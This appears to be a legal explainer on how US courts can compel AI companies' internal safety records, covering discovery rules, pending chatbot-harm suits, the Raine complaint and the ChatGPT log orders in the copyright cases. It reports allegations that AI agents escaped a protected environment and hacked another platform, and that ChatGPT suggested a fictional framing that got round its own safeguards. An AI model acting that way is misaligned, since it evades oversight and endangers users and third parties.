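# What internal safety evidence about an AI model a court could compel and understand

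## How can a court make an AI company hand over records?

In a United States civil lawsuit, discovery is the stage before trial in which each side can demand relevant records and testimony from the other. Lawsuits over harm attributed to AI depend heavily on discovery, because a family that blames a chatbot for a death usually has little evidence beyond the conversation, while the company has the test results, safety alerts, staff messages and the AI system itself. Such lawsuits are new, and *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app company's survey of federal dockets and state attorneys general's websites, found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. The law on AI safety records therefore comes mostly from general rules of procedure and from rulings in copyright, trade-secret and discrimination cases, which apply only partly to injury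 cases.

Demands for records often use several technical terms. A model is the program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. It takes in text or other data and computes a response, which depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly, using huge collections of examples and feedback on the model's answers. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, the company has to test the model to learn how it behaves. An evaluation is a structured test, for instance of how often a model offers a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. Red-teaming means trying to make the model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. It is still hard to identify a model's faults by examining its weights, so test records serve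 much of the purpose that design drawings serve in a lawsuit over a car.

### From complaint to trial

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states the alleged facts and the legal claims based on them. The defendant can answer the complaint or ask the judge to dismiss it. If the case continues, the parties meet, set a schedule and start demanding evidence from each other. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal courts and which many states have largely copied, provide four main tools for obtaining that evidence.

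A document request requires a party to produce records, including electronic data, or state its objections, normally within 30 days. Interrogatories are written questions that the other side must answer under oath, with a limit of 25 unless the court allows more. A deposition is live questioning under oath, and each side can ordinarily take ten, each lasting up to seven hours. Corporate-representative depositions suit large companies particularly well because the plaintiff lists subjects, such as self-harm testing before a model's release, and the company must prepare someone to speak for it on them. That person can't avoid a question by saying that another team handled the work. A subpoena can compel evidence from people outside the case, such as a former employee or a contractor that ran tests.

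Companies object to much of what they are asked to hand over, and judges expect the lawyers to try to settle the objections first. If they can't, the requesting side files a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order the company to hand over the records. In federal court, a magistrate judge usually decides the motion, subject to review by the district judge. A company that disobeys the order risks paying the other side's costs, having the court treat disputed facts as established, or in extreme cases losing the case.

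AI companies faced these tools in 2026 mostly in commercial disputes. In August a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must sit for a deposition in four copyright cases, after publishers and authors argued that he had firsthand knowledge of decisions about AI development (Law360, *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits*). That reasoning rests on personal knowledge rather than copyright, so it should also apply in injury cases. It would fit the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where families allege that OpenAI's leadership overruled a safety team's advice to call the police, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). In October another California judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple some documents on an expedited schedule in a trade-secret suit, and called Apple's concerns about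 the preservation of some evidence "well-taken" (Law360, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). A victim's family could raise the same concerns about records that a company routinely deletes.

AI companies can also demand records from those who sue them. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* describes a June ruling in which a magistrate judge made Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. give the image-generator company Midjourney some data on their own use of AI, but refused its broader requests as irrelevant or as covered by the protection for material prepared for litigation. People who sue over a suicide can expect requests for medical records and private messages. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*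 (2025) that the boy's mental health and life circumstances are already part of its defence.

### What a party can demand

Federal Rule 26(b)(1) sets the outer limit. A party may demand any unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence in the case and proportional to the case's needs. For proportionality the judge considers:

- the importance of the issues at stake;
- the amount in controversy;
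- the parties' relative access to the relevant information;
- the parties' resources;
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues;
- whether the burden or expense of the discovery outweighs its likely benefit.

Whether a record is relevant depends on what the plaintiff has pleaded. If the plaintiff claims that the company failed to warn users, records of what its staff knew about the risk are relevant. If the claim is that the design was defective, so are records of the safer alternatives they considered. Lawyers can make more records relevant by adding a claim. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa's suit against OpenAI contains a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). That count will make it hard for OpenAI to argue that records of those tests are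 irrelevant, though they might otherwise have seemed peripheral to a case about what ChatGPT tells teenagers.

A bereaved family does well on most of the proportionality factors. Someone has died, the possible damages are large, and the company has nearly all the information and far more money. The parties mostly dispute how much a given record would help decide the case and what it would cost to produce. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) sorts the arguments against access into claims that the requesting party has not shown a need for the material and claims that trade secrecy, privacy or some other protection shields it regardless of need. The paper calls the combination a Catch-22, since a plaintiff often needs the records to explain why they are necessary.

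In their starkest count, courts declined to order disclosure of the source code for TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, in 21 of 24 proceedings. In *State v. Pickett* (New Jersey, 2021), where the court did order disclosure, the defendant pointed to a similar program called FST. An earlier court order had opened FST's code, and an audit had found a design choice, not apparent from the documentation, that overestimated the likelihood of guilt. *Pickett* was a criminal prosecution in which the defendant challenged the reliability of the state's evidence, and Rule 26 does not require proof of necessity, so the count is a poor guide to the odds in a wrongful-death suit. But the defendant's tactic carries over. A plaintiff who can cite a former employee's account, or a test the company has published, has a better chance than one who asks for everything.

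Most of the pending injury suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts, where Rule 26 does not apply. California's test is broader as written. Material must be relevant to the subject matter of the case, and must either be admissible or seem reasonably calculated to lead to admissible evidence. The judge must still limit a request if its burden, expense or intrusiveness clearly outweighs the likelihood that it will lead to admissible evidence, so the arguments about burden will be much the same as under Rule 26.

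Under either set of rules, a party has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody or control". Control covers records that someone else holds but the party can obtain. Federal courts in California ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the records on demand, while courts in New York have often asked only whether it has the practical ability to do so. For an AI company, the answer may depend on its contracts with outside testers. Raw test results are within its control if it has a right to them, but may not be if it has a right only to a summary. To get records outside the company's control, the plaintiff needs a subpoena, and Cen and colleagues note that outsiders have stronger protection against compelled access. The plaintiff can avoid this by also suing the outsider. The coordinated San Francisco litigation includes Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI, according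 to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so plaintiffs who have sued Microsoft can send it ordinary document requests.

### Discoverable, admissible, public

A company may have to produce a document in discovery even if the rules of evidence keep it from a jury, because under Rule 26 information need not be admissible to be discoverable. Suppose a company adds a self-harm filter a month after a user's death. The plaintiff can demand the records of that change. In federal court, though, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the plaintiff from using the change to prove negligence or a defect, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. (It allows other uses, such as showing that the filter was feasible if the company denies it.) In California, the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974)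 that the equivalent state rule does not cover strict product liability, which is one of the main claims against OpenAI there. The same record could therefore reach a jury in San Francisco Superior Court but not in the city's federal court.

The parties exchange discovery privately, usually under a protective order that limits who may see the records and how they may use them. The public gains a strong claim to see a record only when someone files it with the court or shows it at trial, and a judge can still seal it then. OpenAI filed Adam Raine's chat transcripts under seal in November 2025. By mid-December his family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and OpenAI wrote that it would follow the court's decision.

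### What can stop a case before discovery

A plaintiff must state a plausible claim before seeing any internal records, or a judge can dismiss the complaint. Law360 reported in *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* that in June 2026 a federal judge in California permanently dismissed a trade-secret suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it had twice failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used xAI's confidential information. Families suing over chatbots start in a better position than xAI did because they often have the chat transcript.

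The main ruling in such a case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI in Florida's federal court in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed to discovery, without deciding whether Garcia's allegations were true. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and she treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

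A company could also invoke Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post. This defence fits a chatbot poorly because the company's own model generates the text. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected it for chatbots. That may overstate how much case law there is, because Moen found only one substantive ruling in all the chatbot-harm cases surveyed. That ruling was the Garcia order, and the main defences in that case did not include Section 230.

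A company can also use its terms of service to demand arbitration, a private procedure with narrower discovery and no public docket. Microsoft tried this against ChatGPT users who accused it of undermining OpenAI through an exclusive cloud-computing deal. The attempt failed in September 2026, although the judge dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The ruling does little to settle whether OpenAI's terms bind the parents of a dead teenager, partly because minors can usually back out of contracts.

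Settlements have kept more evidence out of public view than any of these defences. The parties in Garcia announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, less than eight months after the ruling, and Garcia dismissed the case with prejudice (meaning she cannot bring it again) on 15 October. Three other family suits against the company ended in the same month. The settlement terms are not on the docket. Cen and colleagues see a wider pattern in AI litigation, in which disclosure orders have often exposed clear flaws and led to settlement. If so, discovery can help a family get compensation without producing findings that later plaintiffs can cite.

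Bankruptcy further complicates access to records. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and on 4 November the judge approved a procedure for selling its business, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private suits against the company, but not a state's action to enforce its safety or consumer laws. A sale may also move the records to a new owner. State attorneys general have told the court that it must address privacy and the protection of minors before any sale of the data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

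### States, agencies and prosecutors

Most state attorneys general can issue civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to get a company's files before they sue, rather than waiting for discovery. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, has similar powers, but it must ask a federal court to enforce a demand that a company resists. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

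Prosecutors have even stronger tools, including grand jury subpoenas and search warrants. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation of it, according to Rinkerman (2026). Private plaintiffs cannot simply collect what investigators find, because grand jury material is secret and the FTC keeps its files confidential while it investigates. But plaintiffs can ask the company for the same documents, and a company that has already gathered and sorted them for the government has a weak argument that producing them is too burdensome.

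### The cases pending in December 2026

The largest group is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which brings suits from across California before one judge for shared pretrial work. Seven plaintiffs applied for coordination, predicting "wide ranging discovery of terabytes of electronically stored data". OpenAI supported the application, but Adam Raine's father opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. He also stayed them and barred discovery motions until a coordination trial judge took over, but required the parties to keep negotiating over requests already in dispute. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had taken over and approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to Focal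 News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, mainly accusing it of misleading consumers about safety. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some also want limits on self-improving models whose alignment with human values OpenAI cannot demonstrate, as Xinhua reported in *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). To decide whether OpenAI misled consumers, a court may need to compare what the company published with what its own tests found. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued five AI developers over "loss of control" incidents in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint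 for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want further development halted.

| Proceeding | Court | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases (No. 5431), including Raine | San Francisco Superior Court | Lead lawyers approved August 2026; no trial date known |
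| Eight states v. OpenAI | A state court in each state | Filed 14 October 2026; no ruling by 25 October |
| Florida v. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Florida state court | Filed June 2026; no ruling by 25 October |
| Seven Tumbler Ridge suits v. OpenAI and Altman | Federal, Northern District of California | Filed 29 April 2026 |
| Gavalas v. Google, over a suicide linked to its Gemini chatbot | Federal, Northern District of California | Filed March 2026 |
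| Advocacy groups v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | San Francisco Superior Court | Filed 12 November 2026 |

A proposed class action over sexual deepfakes made with xAI's Grok is also moving ahead. In September, a federal judge refused to pause it or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims against OpenAI in parallel. Each judge could rule differently on the same request for test results. But the eight October suits share their lawyers, who would learn from the records produced in one suit what to request in the other seven.

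## What safety records do AI labs keep, and what would each prove?

A document request has to describe what it seeks, so a plaintiff's lawyers need some idea of what the company has. No lab publishes an inventory of its safety files, but labs describe much of their testing in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Building a model also makes certain records almost unavoidable. A company may hold automated safety scores for billions of messages but only a memo of a few pages on its decision to launch a model.

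### Training and the rules for behaviour

Engineers begin by assembling training data, which for a large model runs to trillions of words, too many for anyone to read. The useful records for an injury case are the much smaller ones about the data: lists of sources, the filters engineers applied, and notes on what they removed. A plaintiff could learn from them whether the company left in forums that encourage suicide or trained the model on children's chats. But a harmful answer is hard to trace to particular documents, so these records matter less in an injury case than in a copyright case, where the copying itself is the alleged wrong.

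Safety fine-tuning is further training on examples of how the model should respond to sensitive requests. Staff and contractors write some of the examples and rank competing answers according to written guidelines. Other models now generate many more examples. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, lists about 13,000 prompts for example answers and 33,000 for rankings. Current collections are probably far larger. The guidelines may be more useful to a plaintiff than the examples. An instruction to prefer warm, agreeable answers, with no exception for users in crisis, would be written evidence of a design choice.

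Some labs also write a specification, a rulebook for the model's behaviour. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec in dated editions, so anyone can look up which rules applied on a given day. The drafts, the comments on them and the reasons for each change stay inside the company. A specification is evidence of what the company intended, but it is weaker evidence of how the model behaved, because training the model to follow the rules can fail.

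### Tests before release

An evaluation's records include the score, a transcript of every prompt and answer, a grade for each answer, and the grading instructions. Researchers design the test, and software may then run it thousands of times on each of many versions of the model. An expert can use the transcripts to check whether the grader passed answers that a psychiatrist would consider dangerous.

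OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, for example, compares scores for the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with those for an update launched on 3 October. The share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a test of mental-health conversations, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on a test of emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI used other language models to grade the answers, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. A person harmed in September 2025 would want to know when OpenAI first saw the 27.3% figure, which only the dated test runs can establish. OpenAI created both tests for the October launch, so it may not have had that figure in August.

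Red-team logs contain the testers' conversations with the model and notes on which attacks worked. The testers may be employees, contractors or outside specialists, and they produce a lot of text. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks with a 2022 paper on red-teaming. The most damaging entry for a company would be a conversation from before launch that closely resembles the plaintiff's, because it would mean that testers had already seen the same failure.

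Labs produce far fewer interpretability reports, which researchers write as memos or papers backed by experimental data. One might describe a pattern inside the model that tracks whether a user seems suicidal, even while the model answers normally. A plaintiff could argue that the company should have used this pattern to trigger a safeguard, though researchers still disagree about how reliable such findings are.

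Before a release, safety and product staff summarise the results in a launch-review memo for the executives who decide whether to go ahead. The memo may be short, but it can record in one place what the company knew, which risks it accepted and who approved them. Anthropic publishes something similar in its risk reports. The company now rates alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions) as "low" rather than "very low", according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 commentary on the website LessWrong. A plaintiff would want drafts of the report, to see whether anyone had argued for a worse rating. Such evidence would help more in a suit over an AI agent that acted against its developers' intentions than in one over a suicide.

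### Records of a model in use

A system prompt is the instructions, sometimes only a few pages long, that a company gives a model before the user's first message. Product staff write it and can change it often, so the version history matters as much as the text. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "some regressions" in how the models handled discussions of suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt on its own site, claude.ai.

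A product's prompt matters in a lawsuit for two reasons. First, it can make the same model safer in one product than in another. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the handling of harmful requests, compared with the bare model that other companies can build on. A plaintiff therefore needs the exact prompt used in the chats at issue. Second, staff can rewrite a prompt much faster than retrain a model. If a few added sentences would have prevented the harmful answers, the company will find it hard to argue that a safer design was impractical.

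Software also scores users' messages for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. The resulting safety flags are too numerous for any team to read. People write the policy that sets which score triggers a response, what the response is, and when a human looks at the conversation. A plaintiff needs that policy as well as the flags, because a high score proves little without evidence of what was supposed to happen next.

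When something goes wrong, staff usually write an incident report with a timeline, a suspected cause and a list of fixes. In their November 2026 complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups allege that hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a protected environment in July and hacked into another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. The alerts and the incident report should show whether it did. The groups also cite reports that several developers later investigated dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. If those reports are right, the developers should have many incident files, and a company will find it hard to argue that the later events were unforeseeable.

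Staff messages, including emails, chats and comments on shared documents, are likely to be the largest body of human writing in the company's files. Most are irrelevant, and a joke or a complaint can look worse years later than it did at the time. But they may be the only record of why people made a decision, or of an objection that never reached the launch memo.

### What system cards leave out

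System cards have become very long, but they cover so many subjects that each gets little space. The card for Claude Fable 5 runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another LessWrong commentary. A June 2026 card from Anthropic has about three pages on suicide and self-harm, according to its contents list, in a chapter that also covers child safety, eating disorders and political bias.

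Labs mostly publish scores, comparisons with earlier models and a few examples. For example, OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, states that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and human red-teaming, and applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. This comparison does not show how often either model failed. OpenAI refers readers to the full system card, but system cards rarely include the complete test prompts and answers, the results for versions the company rejected, or objections from staff. Labs have good reasons to withhold some of this. Published prompts can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test, and publishing successful attacks can help people repeat them.

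The cards are still useful to plaintiffs because labs admit some weaknesses in them. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, while doing about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Transcripts of those tests must exist, and a lawyer can request them specifically. In the eight state suits that accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers, a card that left out a bad result could itself be evidence.

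### Matching the records to a legal claim

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the company owed the injured person a duty of care, that it breached the duty by being less careful than a reasonable company, and that the breach caused the harm. The judge decides whether a duty exists, giving heavy weight to whether the harm was foreseeable.

Strict product liability does not require carelessness. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The state's supreme court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that, under the risk-benefit test, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. An AI company would probably need its own test results to do that, which weakens any argument that those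 results are irrelevant. The test also considers the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a safer design existed. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the company knew of the danger or could have known from the science of the time.

Punitive damages require stronger proof than compensatory damages. California's Civil Code demands clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. To get punitive damages from a company, a plaintiff must also tie the conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. A warning that reached the chief executive is therefore much stronger evidence for punitive damages than the same warning in a channel that only engineers read.

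| Record | Element it bears on most | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data records | Breach or defect | Whether the company filtered out harmful material |
| Safety fine-tuning data | Breach or defect | Which kinds of answer the company rewarded |
| Model specification and drafts | Breach or defect; safer design | Which rules the company adopted, and which it dropped |
| Evaluation results and transcripts | Defect; knowledge | How often the model failed, and when staff found out |
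| Red-team logs | Duty (foreseeability); knowledge | Whether testers had already met the same failure |
| Interpretability reports | Safer design | Whether the company could have detected the danger inside the model |
| Launch-review memos | Knowledge; punitive damages | Who accepted which risk |
| System prompts and their history | Safer design; causation | Which instructions applied in the user's chats, and how easily staff could change them |
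| Safety flags | Knowledge; causation | What the software detected about this user, and what followed |
| Incident reports | Duty (foreseeability); knowledge | Whether similar harm had happened before |
| Staff messages | Knowledge; punitive damages | Why people made a decision, and who objected |

### The Raine complaint

Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025) shows what a family can allege about an AI company before discovery. The parents had their son Adam's chats, press reports about OpenAI and the company's own publications. No court has tested their allegations about what happened inside OpenAI.

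They allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event by one day. They say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They quote an OpenAI employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI maintains that GPT-4o passed thorough mental-health testing before release, according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025).

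Both accounts could be true if the tests were quick and easy to pass. The original test plan, the dated evaluation runs and the launch memo would establish which tests OpenAI planned and which it dropped. However, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published three months after the launch, states that outside red-teamers had access to versions of the model from early March 2024. Their logs would show how much of that work concerned self-harm. Staff messages and depositions would be needed to establish whether Altman overruled anyone. These launch records would be useful well beyond one family's case because, as Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains, the coordinated California suits arise from the same model.

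The parents also object to the kind of test OpenAI used. They point to its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm category when each test consisted of one prompt, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. From this they infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. The 2024 test code and transcripts would confirm or refute that directly. The date of the 73.5% result is just as important. If OpenAI first ran that test in the summer of 2025, after Adam's death in April, the score may help to prove a defect but not what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT. (The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, in which case the length of the conversation explains only part of the drop.)

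On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. In their *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025, the parents treat this as an admission and argue that OpenAI either found the problem during testing and released the model anyway, or found it in the following months and kept the product on sale. Internal research notes could show when OpenAI found the problem.

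The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Yet the last photograph he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0%. That score would support a claim that the detector was defective, but it would also make it harder to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger that night.

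The complaint does not explain how the parents obtained these scores before discovery. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so someone could have run Adam's chats through it after he died. The timestamps in the original logs would show whether the flags existed at the time of the chats, and the escalation policy would show whether any of them should have reached a person. If nobody saw them, the court will have to decide whether an automated score counts as something the company knew. OpenAI is already arguing in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

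In their amended complaint, the parents added a claim that OpenAI deliberately relaxed its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged. Their lawyers said this changed the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages (Ostrovsky, *TIME*, 2025). The published rules did change. Guidelines from 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The Model Spec of May 2024 told it to offer support and crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". The parents allege that a February 2025 edition removed self-harm from the list of disallowed content, but concede that it still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

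The parents read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, which goes further than its wording. The published texts don't show why OpenAI changed the rule, but drafts and meeting notes might. If clinicians had advised OpenAI that a flat refusal could leave a suicidal person feeling abandoned, the change would look like a safety decision, perhaps a mistaken one. If product managers had argued for it with figures on time spent in the app, the parents would have a much stronger case for punitive damages.

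The parents propose a safer design in which ChatGPT ends conversations about self-harm, and they note that it already refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics. Recognising a request for lyrics is easier than judging whether a person is in danger, which weakens the comparison. Records of any trial of such a cut-off, including how often it interrupted people who were not at risk, would be better evidence. The Daily Journal reported in August 2025 that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental-health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. The parents would still need older records to prove that the improvement was feasible while Adam was alive.

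OpenAI's answer, filed in November 2025, focuses on causation. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company states that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. NBC News reported that the company also blames his misuse of the product. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also invokes Section 230.

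The full transcripts can test parts of this defence. In one exchange the parents quote, ChatGPT offered to help if Adam was asking for a piece of writing. He then said he was building a character. If that was the first time the excuse came up, ChatGPT suggested the way around its own safeguard. The parents also allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded Adam's age as 16. The account data would confirm or refute this, and if it is true, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on its age rule. No internal record can establish what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation. The closest evidence would be any experiments OpenAI ran on whether its interventions lead people to seek help, but those would describe users in general.

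## Can a court get chat logs and safety flags, and what if they were deleted?

The Raines could quote their son's conversations because they had them. Other plaintiffs may not have the chats, either because the user deleted them or because the user is the person who attacked the plaintiff, and then only the company has a copy. The most detailed rulings on getting such copies come from copyright suits in New York, where a federal court has ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 100 million ChatGPT conversations.

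### The ChatGPT logs in the copyright cases

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers and groups of authors also sued. District Judge Sidney Stein now oversees the combined litigation, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides its discovery disputes. OpenAI's logs record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered, so they could show how often ChatGPT reproduced articles.

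In May and June 2024, the publishers asked OpenAI for logs related to their content. That date, and much of the detail below about OpenAI's conduct, comes from the publishers' July 2026 motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), which is one side's account. OpenAI told them that it could not readily search the logs, and it kept deleting chats that users had erased or had held in ChatGPT's temporary mode.

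In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop the deletions. On 13 May Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on. Days later she refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). In June Judge Stein told OpenAI to keep preserving the logs, Law360 (2025) reported. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, under an agreement the court approved in October, but it had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

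Meanwhile, the parties were negotiating over a sample, because OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, describes how the talks broke down. In July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million for the publishers' works and produce only the matches. The publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Judge Wang did so on 7 November. When she refused to reconsider, she wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind after removing personal details from all 20 million chats or never intended to produce them. Judge Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026.

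By then OpenAI had delivered a first version, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". The publishers received a more readable version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering facts.

They also wanted two older collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. On 9 March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce both and to agree with the plaintiffs on how to de-identify the chats, in a ruling quoted by the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The chats predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A plaintiff in an injury case would have a similar reason to want chats from before a safety update, because those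 chats would show how the product behaved without it.

The parties disagree about why these collections entered the case so late. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) called them "recently discovered". The News Plaintiffs say they asked for the larger collection by name in June 2025 without knowing what was in it, and that OpenAI had compiled and de-identified it by June 2023. OpenAI told them in May 2026 that the collection had been available for inspection since April 2025 on the computer that held the training data.

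The dispute matters beyond copyright because a judge weighing the burden of a request relies heavily on what the company says its systems can do. In May 2025 an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, declared under oath that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The News Plaintiffs say that Monaco admitted the opposite at a second deposition in April 2026, which Judge Wang had ordered after finding him poorly prepared for the first. The public version of their motion redacts most of the testimony. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), and defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on discovery. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

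Early in a corporate-representative deposition, a family's lawyers can ask which collections of chats the company's own researchers have already assembled. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It must have run some kind of detector over many chats to produce that figure, so it would struggle to argue that it cannot find such conversations.

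### The privacy objection

OpenAI had serious objections to handing over the chats. It argued that 99.99% of the sampled chats had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and its security chief wrote that the demand "disregards long-standing privacy protections", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. The people in those chats had no say in whether the chats were handed over. Law360 (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier called the order to keep chats that users wanted to delete an "unprecedented" privacy violation.

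Removing names may not protect someone who has told ChatGPT about their job, illness and home town. In its November 2025 objection to Judge Wang's order, OpenAI cited Paul Ohm's 2010 law review article on the failure of anonymisation. It also cited guidance from the Sedona Conference, a group of judges and lawyers, that a party may use searches to find the relevant electronic records, which would have exposed far fewer people.

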